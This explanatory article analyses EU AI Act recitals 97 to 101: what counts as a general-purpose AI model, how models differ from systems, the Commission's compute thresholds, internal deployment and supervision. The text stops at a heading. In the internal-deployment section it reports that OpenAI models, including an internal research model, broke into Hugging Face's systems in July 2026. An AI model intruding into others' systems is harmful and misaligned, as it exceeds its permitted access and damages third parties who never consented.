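# Recitals 97 to 101 of the EU AI Act: what a general-purpose AI model is and what its provider owes downstream companies

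## What the five recitals say and what legal force they have

The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence and applies directly in every member state. Most of its rules concern AI systems, the finished products that people and organisations use. The Act bans a few practices, sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems in fields such as policing and credit scoring, and requires chatbot makers to ensure that users know they are dealing with a machine. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, which are trained components, such as the language models behind ChatGPT, that one company can supply and many others can build into their own products. According to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*, the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and the rules for these models began to apply on 2 August 2025.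 The European Commission enforces them through its AI Office.

Recitals 97 to 101 explain the vocabulary of that chapter and the reason for its main documentation duty. A recital is a numbered paragraph in the preamble of an EU law. The EU treaties require legislators to give reasons for the laws they adopt, which they do in the recitals. The AI Act opens with 180 recitals, followed by 113 articles that contain the rules. Articles use "shall", while recitals use "should". A company can be fined for breaching an article, but recitals impose no obligations of their own.

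Each of the five recitals relates to a particular provision of the Act. The summaries below follow the final text, which the Council of the European Union issued for signature in May 2024 and the EU published in its law gazette, the Official Journal, on 12 July 2024.

| Recital | Content | Provision it explains |
|---|---|---|
| 97 | An AI model is a component of an AI system and not a system on its own. Generality and competence at many distinct tasks mark out a general-purpose model. The provider's duties begin when the model reaches the EU market; earlier research and prototyping fall outside. | Article 3(63), general-purpose AI model; Article 3(9), placing on the market |
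| 98 | A model with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data using self-supervision at scale, should count as general and as competent at many tasks. | Article 3(63) |
| 99 | Large generative models, which produce text, audio, images or video, are a typical example. | Article 3(63) |
| 100 | A system that contains a general-purpose model is a general-purpose AI system when the model gives it the capability to serve a variety of purposes. | Article 3(66), general-purpose AI system |
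| 101 | Companies that build on a model need to understand it, so its provider should document it for them and, on request, for the authorities. | Article 53(1)(a), documentation for the authorities; Article 53(1)(b), information for companies that build on the model |

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and their count is the usual measure of a model's size. Self-supervision is training in which the correct answers come from the data itself, as when a model learns to predict the next word of a text. A provider is whoever develops a model or system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. For the minimum content of the documentation, Recital 101 refers to "specific annexes" without numbering them. They are Annex XI for point (a) and Annex XII for point (b), as the list of annexes from EU-OSHA (2024), the EU's workplace safety agency,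 confirms.

### The definition in Article 3(63)

Three of the five recitals depend on one definition. Article 3(63) is a single long sentence, which the German regulator divides into four parts in the Bundesnetzagentur's *General-purpose AI models*. The third of those parts holds several conditions at once, so a finer division is more useful:

- The thing in question is "an AI model". The Act never defines that term, although Article 3(1) defines "AI system" at length.
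- The definition covers models "trained with a large amount of data using self-supervision at scale", but the word "including" stands in front of this phrase and makes it an illustration. A model trained in some other way can still qualify. Recital 97 mentions unsupervised and reinforcement learning as well.
- The model "displays significant generality". No article attaches a measure to these words.
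- It is "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks". The test is what the model can do, so a provider that advertises its model for a single purpose does not escape the definition by doing so.
- All this holds "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market". The examples in recital 97 are software libraries, APIs (connections through which one program calls another over a network), direct downloads and physical copies.
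- The model "can be integrated into a variety of downstream systems or applications". Other products, in other words, can build on it.
- An exception removes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market.

The exception lasts only until the model is placed on the market, which Article 3(9) defines as making it available on the EU market for the first time. Under Article 3(10), making a model available means supplying it for distribution or use as part of a commercial activity, even free of charge. A company that releases a free model as part of its business therefore loses the exception on the day of release. Before release, Recital 97 is slightly stricter than Article 3(63) because it covers models used for the "sole purpose" of research, development and prototyping, and the article does not include the word "sole".

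Two broader exclusions in Article 2 overlap with this one. Article 2(6) exempts from the whole Act models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) also exempts research, testing and development activity before a model is placed on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. A laboratory that trains a model and never releases it can usually rely on more than one of these provisions.

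### What a recital can and cannot do

Some content in the five recitals, most obviously the figure of one billion parameters, appears in no article of the AI Act. Whether that matters depends on a rule that the EU's highest court laid down long before the Act.

The usual starting point is *Nilsson & Ors* (1998), Case C-162/97, which began as a criminal prosecution in Sweden and involved national rules on cattle breeding. The European Court of Justice held that the preamble to an EU directive could not authorise such rules, because a preamble "has no binding legal force" and nobody can rely on it "as a ground for derogating from the actual provisions" of the law it introduces. The judges added that the preamble passage in question did not contradict the directive's provisions anyway.

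Seven years later, the European Court of Justice repeated the rule in *Deutsches Milch-Kontor* (2005), Case C-136/04, a dispute about export refunds on cheese. It added a second limit, that a recital cannot justify reading a provision in a way clearly contrary to its wording. The Court has kept to that formula since.

Within those limits, authorities and courts read the articles in light of the recitals, as *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, a page on an independent information site about the Act, explains. Recitals help most where an article uses a vague term such as "significant generality". A court deciding whether a model displays significant generality may start from the assumption in recital 98 that a billion-parameter model trained by large-scale self-supervision does.

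The court cannot substitute recital 98's parameter count for the definition in Article 3(63). A model with two billion parameters that can only transcribe speech is not a general-purpose AI model, because the article requires a model to be capable of a wide range of distinct tasks and a recital cannot waive that requirement. A model with 800 million parameters that meets every element of the definition is a general-purpose AI model, since no article sets a minimum size.

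Recital 97 states that the duties for models should "in any case not apply" when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. No article expressly contains this exemption. A company that wants to rely on it would therefore do better to argue from Article 3(9) that a model never supplied to anyone outside the company has not been placed on the market. That argument is reasonable and the recital supports it, but its legal basis has to be the article. Recital 101 is much less difficult, because Article 53(1) imposes both of the documentation duties that the recital describes.

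The Commission's guidelines have even less legal force. They do not bind companies or courts, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. After the Act's adoption, the Commission announced that its AI Office would clarify what counts as a general-purpose model, with help from research at the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service. This led to the guidelines of 18 July 2025, C(2025) 5045, a copy of which is on PPC Land (2025), a marketing news site. They explain how the Commission reads the Act and include an indicative threshold based on training compute, 10^23 floating-point operations, whereas the threshold in recital 98 is based on the number of parameters.

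Providers would still be mistaken to ignore the guidelines, because they set out the views of the Commission, which alone supervises and enforces the rules for general-purpose models and can fine providers under them. A provider that departs from the guidelines may be right about the law, but it may have to go to court to show it.

### How the wording came about

The Commission's proposal of 21 April 2021 had no rules for general-purpose models. Smuha (2025), in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, connects their later addition with the rapid spread of generative AI. That is right for the final rules, but the idea of regulating general-purpose technology is slightly older. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted its negotiating position on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. The Council's text already contained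 rules for a "general purpose AI system", which it defined by the provider's intention that the system perform generally applicable functions such as speech recognition or translation. ChatGPT's popularity took EU legislators by surprise in 2023, as Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) describe in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*.

Parliament's position of 14 June 2023 instead put duties on the provider of a "foundation model", which it defined as a model trained on broad data at scale, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to many tasks. This moved the rules from the product to the model inside it, and made them depend on the model's characteristics rather than the provider's intentions.

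Parliament and the Council settled the matter in the last round of talks, from 6 to 8 December 2023. The outcome appears in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), a compromise text of 26 January with a cover note for the member states' ambassadors. The new term, "general purpose AI model", combines the Council's "general purpose" with Parliament's "model". The text also keeps the Council's older term, general-purpose AI system, but redefines it as an AI system based on such a model that can serve a variety of purposes. Some of Parliament's foundation-model definition seems to have survived too. Recitals 98 and 99 use its phrase "distinctive tasks", while Article 3(63) has "distinct tasks". The difference probably has no legal effect.

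The five recitals are numbered 60a to 60e in the January text, where recital 98 appears as 60b. According to the cover note, negotiators did further technical work that month to align the recitals with the articles agreed in December. Some of the preamble's wording is therefore later than the political deal, though the note does not refer specifically to 60b. The substance of recital 98 did not change after the January text. "Among other criteria" became "inter alia" and "as displaying" became "to display", but the figure of a billion parameters stayed the same.

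Neither the recital nor the cover note explains why the figure is one billion parameters, and no published drafting document appears to either. An argument about the figure's purpose therefore has very little to rest on beyond the sentence that contains it. The note gives more background on the other number in the model rules, the amount of training compute above which the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, meaning large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. Negotiators settled on 10^25 floating-point operations, which the note describes as higher than Parliament first wanted and lower than the 10^26 in the Council's mandate. The note mentions parameters only once, as one of the criteria by which the Commission can designate a systemic-risk model individually.

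Parliament approved the compromise on 13 March 2024. This vote replaced the amendments of June 2023, including the term "foundation model", according to a document that the Council of the European Union circulated on 18 March under the same title as the January text. The Council approved the Act on 21 May and the two institutions signed it on 13 June, according to the timeline from European Sources Online.

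### The 2026 amendments

The EU has since amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which dates from 8 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July. Its best-known effect is to delay the requirements for high-risk systems, which now start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. It also bans AI systems that produce non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material.

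The amending regulation leaves Articles 3(9), 3(63), 3(66) and 53, the provisions behind the five recitals, as the legislators adopted them in 2024. In Article 3, it changes only point 14, on safety components, and adds two definitions of company size as points 14a and 14b. The amendment to "Article 53" that appears in its text is to the EU's civil aviation regulation, not the AI Act.

Some neighbouring provisions did change. Under the new Article 56(6), the Commission can no longer approve a code of practice for model providers by implementing act. Instead, it assesses whether the code is adequate and publishes the assessment. Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and help the provider needs, and it now lists AI models among the things supplied. The AI Office gains exclusive power over most systems built on a general-purpose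 model when the providers of the system and the model belong to the same corporate group. The earlier text required them to be the same provider. The Commission keeps the power to update the documentation annexes by delegated act, as recital 101 calls for. The rewritten Article 97 grants this power for five years from 1 August 2024 and extends it automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects.

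## How the recitals separate a model from a system

The AI Act imposes different duties on models and systems, so a company needs to know which of the two it supplies. Under Recital 97, models are "essential components" of AI systems but are not systems on their own. A model becomes part of a system when someone adds further components, such as a user interface, the recital's only example. The rules for general-purpose models still apply to the model inside the finished system, alongside any rules for the system itself.

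The articles help much less with this boundary. The European Commission's *Article 3*, the official online text of the Act's definitions, describes an AI system as machine-based, designed to operate with some autonomy, and able to infer from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. It does not mention models, interfaces or components. A language model running on a server arguably meets that description without any additions. The Act clearly treats the two as different, since Article 3(3) defines the provider of "an AI system or a general-purpose AI model", but only the preamble explains the difference.

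Recital 97 lists APIs among the ways of placing a model on the market. But an API is also an interface, though for programs rather than people, and a commercial API usually comes with content filters and other software around the model. The recitals therefore leave it unclear why a chat window turns a model into a system while an API with filters does not.

### A poorly defined boundary

The difficulty extends beyond the EU. For *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) searched three academic databases for papers since 2012 that define the two terms, screened 896 and kept 37. They also manually reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, with a focus on the EU, the United States and China. In total, they counted 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms but only 43 of "AI model" and related terms.

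Sun and colleagues found the definitions ambiguous and inconsistent, particularly about where the model ends and the system begins. Many sources define a model only by its relation to a system, or define a subtype without defining "model" itself, as the AI Act does with general-purpose models. Most definitions in laws and standards derive from the work of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries. According to Sun and colleagues, the OECD's later revisions made the ambiguity worse.

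They propose their own definitions for systems based on neural networks, in which a model consists of its trained parameters and its architecture, the design that determines how the parameters process an input. A system consists of the model plus other components, including an interface that handles inputs and outputs. They developed these definitions by examining the parts of a language-model product, such as prompts, filters and adapters, one at a time.

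Some of these parts are fairly easy to sort under the definitions. A system prompt, the standing instructions that a company places before a user's message, would belong to the system because it changes neither the parameters nor the architecture. A separate filter that blocks harmful answers would too, even if the filter is itself a small trained model. An adapter, a small set of extra parameters that a company trains to adjust a model's behaviour, is harder to sort. The extra parameters suggest that it belongs to the model, but the company can store it in a separate file and switch it off.

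Whether a component belongs to the model or the system can determine who is responsible when something goes wrong. Sun and colleagues discuss a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot application, of producing obscene material. The court blamed them rather than the developer of the underlying model because components they had added to the system had elicited the material. Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT in 2023, partly over the personal data used in training, and allowed it back after OpenAI added disclosures to the service. The disputed data may have remained in the model.

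The proposal would make the line between a model and a system easier to apply, but it has no legal force and does not settle how to classify a model offered through an API. Such a model has an interface that processes inputs and outputs, so on these definitions it looks like a system. For providers of general-purpose models, the model rules apply either way, and the classification affects only whether the system rules apply as well.

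### General-purpose AI systems

Under Recital 100, a system that contains a general-purpose model is a general-purpose AI system when, "due to this integration", it can serve a variety of purposes. A chatbot that drafts letters, explains tax forms and writes code is a clear example. A tool that uses the same model only to rank job applicants is an ordinary AI system, because its developer has narrowed what the product can do.

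Recital 100 and Article 3(66) describe a general-purpose AI system slightly differently. The article requires the system to be versatile in direct use "as well as for integration in other AI systems". Under the recital, the system can be used directly "or" built into other systems. Read literally, the article would exclude a chatbot that people can use directly but other companies cannot build into their products. The recital's version makes more sense, and the article's wording is loose enough to allow it.

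The label "general-purpose AI system" has few legal consequences of its own. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* (2024) notes that the chapter on general-purpose models does not cover these systems. They follow the ordinary rules for AI systems, which depend mainly on what the system is for. Article 75(2) does require national authorities to cooperate with the AI Office when they suspect that a general-purpose system with a possible high-risk use breaks the rules. JD Supra's *Zooming in on AI* is therefore nearly right in finding no specific rules for these systems.

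### One model, two products

Suppose a developer trains a large language model, sells access to it through an API and runs its own chatbot. A recruitment firm uses the API to build a tool that ranks job applicants, and sells the tool to employers. Both companies operate in the EU.

| Product | Provider | Main rules |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Developer | Model rules in Article 53, plus Article 55 if the model poses systemic risk |
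| Chatbot | Developer | Transparency rules for systems in Article 50 |
| Recruitment tool | Recruitment firm | High-risk system rules, from 2 December 2027 |

A developer that builds a chatbot on its own model has two sets of duties. As provider of the model, it must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. As provider of the chatbot, it must make sure that users know they are dealing with a machine, and it must mark the chatbot's text and images as artificially generated. The developer is also a "downstream provider", since Article 3(68) covers providers that build a system on their own model.

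The recruitment firm is the provider of its tool. Using someone else's model through an API does not make it the provider of that model, although sufficiently extensive fine-tuning can. Because the tool screens job applicants, the firm will have to manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. Such screening has been a standard example of high-risk AI since the Commission's first proposal in 2021, and Tech Policy Press' *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* contrasts it with a spam filter, which would face no such obligations. The firm needs information about the model to meet these obligations, and the developer must supply that information. The employers that buy the tool are "deployers", the Act's term for those who use a system in their work, and they have lighter duties.

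If an employer skips the tool and uses the developer's chatbot to rank applicants, the employer becomes the system's provider under Article 25(1), because it has changed the system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. The employer would then take on the duties that the recruitment firm has in the main example. From 2 December 2027, when the rules for such high-risk systems start to apply, Article 25(2), as amended in 2026, will require the developer to give the employer technical documentation, warnings about known limitations and, where relevant, access for testing. This requirement does not apply if the developer has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one.

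### Reaching the market inside a product

If the developer had offered only the chatbot and never sold API access, the model rules would still apply. Under Recital 97, a model counts as placed on the market when a provider integrates "an own model into its own AI system" and then makes that system available or puts it into service.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add to the recital's list of ways a model can reach the market. A model can also be supplied through a cloud service, as a copy on a customer's own infrastructure, or inside a website chatbot or mobile app. The guidelines also explain who the provider is when several parties are involved. A company that hires a contractor to develop a model and then releases it is the provider. A developer that uploads its model to another company's online repository remains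 the provider. In a consortium, the provider is usually the coordinator, though the Commission would decide this case by case.

When one company supplies a model in the EU and another builds a product with it, the first is the provider of the model and the second may be the provider of the system, as in the recruitment example. But an American developer might supply its model only to a Canadian software firm, which builds it into a product and sells that product in Germany. The European Commission considers that the model reaches the EU market when the product does, and that the American developer is the model's provider. Because the developer is outside the EU, it would also need an authorised representative there.

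The developer can avoid this by excluding use of its model in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way". The exclusion must cover products intended for the EU as well as direct distribution of the model. If the Canadian firm sells its product in Germany anyway, the Commission would treat that firm as the provider of the model.

This is the least secure part of the Commission's reading. Recital 97 covers only companies that put their own model into their own system. Under Article 3(3), a provider must have developed the model or commissioned it, and the Canadian firm did neither. The American developer supplied nothing in the EU. The Commission reasons that every general-purpose model used in the EU should comply with the Act, which is a sensible aim, but the article does not obviously achieve it. In practice, the Canadian firm would have to document the training of a model it did not train,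 perhaps without the developer's help, so it may well choose another model.

### Models that stay inside the company

Recital 97 makes an exception for models used only internally, if the use is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights. A model that summarises a company's meeting notes probably qualifies. A model that scores employees for promotion does not, because it affects their rights. A model that writes much of the code for the company's main product may be essential to that product and so not qualify, but neither the recital nor the guidelines explain what "essential" means.

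The European Commission turns the exception into a positive rule by including, among its examples of placing a model on the market, internal use that is essential for a product or service or that affects the rights of people in the EU. The Commission's reading goes further than the recital, which removes duties in one situation but does not establish that they arise in all others. It is also hard to reconcile with Article 3(9) and (10), which require supply on the EU market, because a company that uses a model only among its own staff does not seem to supply it to anyone.

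The next sentence of recital 97 adds that models with systemic risk should "always" be subject to the relevant obligations. This seems at least to deny them the internal-use exception. That matters a great deal for the leading AI companies, because their strongest internal models are likely to exceed the training-compute threshold for systemic risk. It is much less clear whether "always" also covers a model that has never reached the market. The Act imposes the duties on providers, and it defines a model's provider as someone who places it on the market. Article 3(63) also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release, so some unreleased models are not general-purpose AI models under the Act.

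*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) sets out the arguments for and against applying the Act to internal deployment, meaning a developer's use of its own models and systems within the company. Pistillo works at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. The case for covering systems is fairly strong. The Act applies to providers that put systems into service, which under Article 3(11) includes supply "for own use in the Union". It applies to deployers in the EU, with no exception for companies that use their own systems, and to companies elsewhere if people use a system's output in the EU. An American developer might therefore come under the Act if its staff in Paris used research results that an internal system had produced in California.

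Models are harder to bring in, because Article 2(1)(a) covers companies that place general-purpose models on the market and does not mention putting them into service. Pistillo offers three replies:

- "Commercial activity" could include a company's use of a model in its own business, as it does in the EU's regulation on deforestation. Pistillo concedes that this would remove most of the difference between placing something on the market and putting it into service.
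- Developers rarely use a bare model internally. They build it into a system with tools and permissions, and then put that system into service for their own staff. Under recital 97, the model inside then counts as placed on the market. Pistillo finds this argument more persuasive than the first.
- If internal general-purpose models and the systems containing them were exempt, the Act would cover internal systems built on weaker models but not those built on the most capable ones.

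Another objection is that a developer could claim the scientific-research exemption in Article 2(6) for an internal model that helps to design its successor. Pistillo reads the exemption narrowly, because recital 25 distinguishes scientific research from "product-oriented" research. To distinguish the two, Pistillo borrows from REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which treats small experiments under controlled conditions differently from product development. By that analogy, a small laboratory study of how models fail could be exempt, while a system that automates research to improve the company's next model would not be. Pistillo concludes that the Act generally covers internal deployment, except for purely scientific uses, but does not cover research and testing before internal deployment.

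The integration argument is the best of the three, but it depends on a sentence in a recital. No article says that integration counts as placement on the market. The internal-use exception supports the argument, because the legislators would have had no reason to exempt only harmless internal use if internal use could never count as placement. Against it, Article 3(11) refers to use "in the Union", while Article 3(10) refers to use "on the Union market", as Pistillo acknowledges. The argument works well for a chatbot that the public uses, but if only the developer's staff can use a tool, a court could reasonably decide that the recital goes further than the article allows.

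The question became more pressing in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) cites OpenAI's finding that an "internal-only research model" had the largest confirmed role, and warns companies not to assume that a model is outside the Act's scope because it stays in-house. Andrš adds that the issue is especially important for AI systems that create new versions of themselves, since this often happens inside the developer's company.

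OpenAI could hardly rely on the internal-use exception if the model posed systemic risk or if the break-in affected people's rights. Its better argument would be that Article 3(63) does not cover a research model not yet on the market. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, thinks the incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be.

### Who supervises the system

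The relationship between model and system also determines which authority a company answers to. The AI Office supervises the models themselves. It gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. National authorities supervise most systems, but not those whose general-purpose model comes from the same company or corporate group, which fall to the AI Office alone. Article 75(1), as the European Union amended it in July 2026, makes four exceptions to this exclusive power:

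- systems related to products under the EU product-safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices;
- systems for critical infrastructure, under point 2 of Annex III;
- certain systems that law enforcement authorities, border authorities and financial institutions provide;
- systems for the administration of justice, under point 8 of Annex III.

The AI Office is also solely responsible for AI systems that form part of very large online platforms and search engines, whoever made the model. A national authority that suspects a breach in any system under the office's control can ask the office to assess it, and the office must reply within four months. The office can inspect premises, impose fines and accept binding commitments from companies.

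In the earlier example, the AI Office supervises the developer's chatbot, and a national authority supervises the recruitment firm's tool. If the developer launched its own recruitment tool, the AI Office would supervise that too, because recruitment is not among the exceptions. Two tools with the same purpose, built on the same model and subject to the same high-risk rules, would then have different supervisors. If the developer bought the recruitment firm, the AI Office would take over supervision of the firm's tool. Independent employers using either tool would stay under national supervision, because the AI Office's exclusive power covers deployers only if they are also the provider or belong to the provider's group.

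## How a model is judged to be general-purpose

A developer has duties under the model rules only if its model is general-purpose, but the definition in Article 3(63) gives no way to measure generality or competence. Recitals 98 and 99 give some guidance, and the European Commission has since added a numerical criterion.

### The billion-parameter indicator

Under Recital 98, a model is assumed to be general and competent at many tasks if it has at least a billion parameters and was trained on a large amount of data "using self-supervision at scale". A billion-parameter model trained only on a few thousand hand-labelled X-rays would meet the size condition but not the training condition.

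The words "inter alia" in recital 98 make the number of parameters one indicator among others, though the recital does not name the others. A smaller model can still qualify as general-purpose, but the recital gives no criteria for deciding whether it does.

Size is easy to check, because developers know how many parameters their models have. The training condition is much vaguer, because the recital does not define "a large amount of data", as the AI Office acknowledged in its *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* of April 2025.

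Recital 99 gives large generative models as an example of general-purpose AI models because they can generate content flexibly and so suit many different tasks. That reason is more useful than the example itself. A large model that generates only piano music is generative but not very flexible, so the recital gives little support for calling it general-purpose.

### From parameters to compute

In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission replaced the parameter count with training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. Its "indicative criterion" for a general-purpose model has two parts:

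- Training used more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP). The presumption of systemic risk starts at 10^25, a hundred times higher.
- The model can generate language, as text or speech, or can generate images or video from text.

The European Commission thought it unfeasible to list the capabilities that make a model general, and it wanted a test that the many companies affected could easily apply. Training compute grows with both the number of parameters and the amount of training data, so a single compute threshold can cover both. The threshold also partly clarifies what recital 98 means by a "large amount of data", which it leaves undefined. According to the Commission, developers typically use roughly 10^23 FLOP to train a billion-parameter model on a lot of data.

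The Commission singled out language because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. In its view, no other kind of output gives models such a wide range of capabilities. Image and video generators usually do less, but those that work from text can produce a great variety of images and videos. The criterion is narrower than recital 99, which mentions audio without limiting it to speech and does not require images or video to be generated from text.

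In April 2025, the AI Office proposed a threshold of 10^22 FLOP, a tenth of the final figure, for any model that could generate text or images. It based this on four reference models, two of which were language models with about a billion parameters, trained with only 2 × 10^22 and 3 × 10^21 FLOP. The final guidelines drop both. The Commission explains that non-commercial groups had trained such models purely for research, so they didn't represent the models the Act should cover. It now uses eight reference models, all but one trained with roughly 10^23 FLOP or more. The law firm Freshfields notes that fewer models will be presumed general-purpose as a result.

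The explanation is reasonable, but it shows how much the threshold depends on which models the Commission picks. Recital 98 does not distinguish between commercial and academic models, so a university's billion-parameter model could satisfy it and still fall well below the Commission's threshold.

The April paper also gave a model trained only on code as an example of a model that might be too narrow to qualify. The July guidelines omit this example and state that "text" includes code, so a coding model above the threshold now meets the criterion. Its provider could still argue that the model is too narrow, but could no longer rely on the Commission's example.

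### Working out the compute

For many large language models, developers can estimate training compute with a short formula:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, that the model processes during training. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token: two to process the token and four to work out how the parameter should change. The formula is for dense models, which use all their parameters for every token.

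A model with one billion parameters must be trained on about 16.7 trillion tokens (10^23 ÷ (6 × 10^9)) to reach 10^23 FLOP. A model with ten billion parameters needs a tenth as many. At the threshold proposed in April 2025, the billion-parameter model would have needed 1.67 trillion tokens.

The European Commission gives the sizes of its eight unnamed reference models and explains how it estimated their compute. Five of them are enough to show where the recital and the guidelines differ.

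| Reference model | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | At least a billion parameters | Above 10^23 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, language | 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion | 7.5 × 10^22 | Yes | No |
| Model B, images | 1 billion | Not given | About 10^23 | Yes | Borderline |
| Model C, language | 600 million | 36 trillion | 1.3 × 10^23 | No | Yes |
| Model G, language | 2.6 billion | 10 trillion, with repeats | 1.5 × 10^23 | Yes | Yes |
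| Model H, language | 1 billion | Not given | 6.5 × 10^23 | Yes | Yes |

Model C is smaller than the models recital 98 describes but exceeds the compute threshold. The two criteria are compatible because the recital does not exclude smaller models.

Model A is harder to classify. It has nearly four times the recital's minimum size, and its 3.3 trillion training tokens are a large amount of data. If its training was self-supervised, as is usual for language models, recital 98 suggests that it is general-purpose. But the Commission's criterion suggests that it is not, because it would have needed about 4.4 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. A court would probably give more weight to the recital than to the guidelines. However, the Commission has said that it will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so the provider of a model like this is unlikely to face a case soon.

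Model G's developer had only 61 billion tokens of data and trained the model on them 164 times. The formula counts every repetition, so the total reaches 10 trillion tokens. A single pass would have taken about 10^21 FLOP, around 1% of the threshold. Compute therefore measures how much training a model received, which is not quite the same as the recital's "large amount of data".

The two tests can also give different results for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Suppose a model has 30 billion parameters, uses three billion for each token, and trains on five trillion tokens. Its training compute is about 9 × 10^22 FLOP, just under the threshold, although it has 30 times as many parameters as the recital requires.

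Developers can also estimate compute from their hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. The Commission used this method for Model B, which took 200,000 chip-hours. Assuming the chips ran at 50% of peak speed, it estimated about 10^23. In April, the AI Office had assumed 56% for what appears to be the same model and estimated 1.2 × 10^23.

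The Commission accepts any method of estimating compute that is, in the provider's best judgement, accurate to within 30%. A provider that reports 8 × 10^22 FLOP could therefore be slightly over the threshold. This imprecision is tolerable because the criterion is only indicative.

### Exceptions in both directions

In its FAQ on the guidelines, the European Commission describes the criterion as "not an absolute rule". A model above the threshold is not general-purpose if it can do only a narrow set of tasks, while one below it can still qualify if it is general and competent enough.

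Most of the examples in the guidelines are narrow models trained with 10^24 FLOP, ten times the threshold:

- A speech transcription model generates text, so it meets the criterion. If it can only transcribe, it is not general-purpose.
- The Commission treats a model that increases the resolution of images in the same way. But such a model starts from an image rather than from text, so it does not seem to meet the criterion in the first place. The example may be left over from the April draft, which covered all image generation.
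- A chess model does not generate language, images or video, so it fails the criterion despite its compute. Its narrow range of tasks confirms the result.
- A music generator that works from text prompts meets the criterion because sung lyrics count as speech, but it is not general-purpose if it can only make music.

According to *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024), the first two models known to have exceeded 10^23 FLOP both played the board game Go. They were AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in 2017.

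The guidelines give no example of the opposite exception, a model that is general-purpose despite failing the criterion. The April draft gave the example of a speech model that benchmarks showed to be about as capable as general-purpose text models. That example became unnecessary because the final criterion covers speech directly.

ESM3, an AI model for proteins, might count as general-purpose. It does not communicate in human language, so it fails the Commission's criterion on the ordinary meaning of "generate language". *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that it is still general-purpose, partly because many biological applications work with protein sequences and could build on the model. The argument has some force, since neither Article 3(63) nor recital 98 mentions language. It is harder to decide whether many tasks within one science amount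 to a "wide range". The Commission's examples do not settle this, because they exclude a weather model only if its tasks are narrow.

### Is compute a good proxy?

Rahman and colleagues, at the research group Epoch AI, identified 81 models above the 10^23 FLOP threshold in April 2024 and estimated that training at the threshold cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. By July 2025, Epoch AI had found at least 201, with another 126 that might exceed the threshold, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. The total is probably much higher now. These counts are worldwide and include narrow models, so they do not show how many models the EU rules cover, but they suggest that a fixed threshold will reach more developers each year as computing gets cheaper.

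Whether compute is the right thing to measure is a separate question. Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025), in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, argue that it is becoming a poor proxy. Their paper is from the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank, and Amazon and Microsoft were among the members that supported the project. They make three main points:

- Companies and regulators will spend their effort on whether a model crosses the line, and perhaps on gaming it, instead of on what the model can do.
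- Any proxy will include some models that it should leave out and miss others that it should include.
- Developers increasingly improve models by means other than scale. One is distillation, in which a large model helps to train a small one. Others are better data, reinforcement learning and combinations of small, specialised models.

Distillation is the most serious difficulty. When a developer distils a larger model into a smaller one, the Commission does not require it to count the compute that went into training the larger model, even though the smaller one inherits some of its abilities. Specialised models are less of a concern, because the rules are not supposed to cover a model that does one thing well. But a product that combines a dozen specialised models might do as much as a chatbot. If none of them were general-purpose, the product would fall outside the model rules and would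 not count as a general-purpose AI system.

Meyers and colleagues suggest the number of users as an alternative threshold that would be easier to measure and harder to game. That could work for systemic risk, the focus of much of their argument, but it does not measure generality, because a model that only translates might have hundreds of millions of users.

The Commission concedes in the guidelines that compute is "an imperfect proxy", but argues that it is fairly easy to estimate and that nothing better is available yet. This argument is persuasive for a criterion that allows exceptions in both directions, but would be much less persuasive if the threshold were a binding rule. The Commission also says it may use benchmarks in future and will look for other criteria that smaller companies can apply easily.

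The European Commission does not appear to have changed the criterion so far. In May 2026, the publication page for its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) still showed the original date of 18 July 2025 and no revised version. Later dates for the guidelines may refer to their formal adoption, which was due once they had been translated into all EU languages, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025).

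### Testing what a model can do

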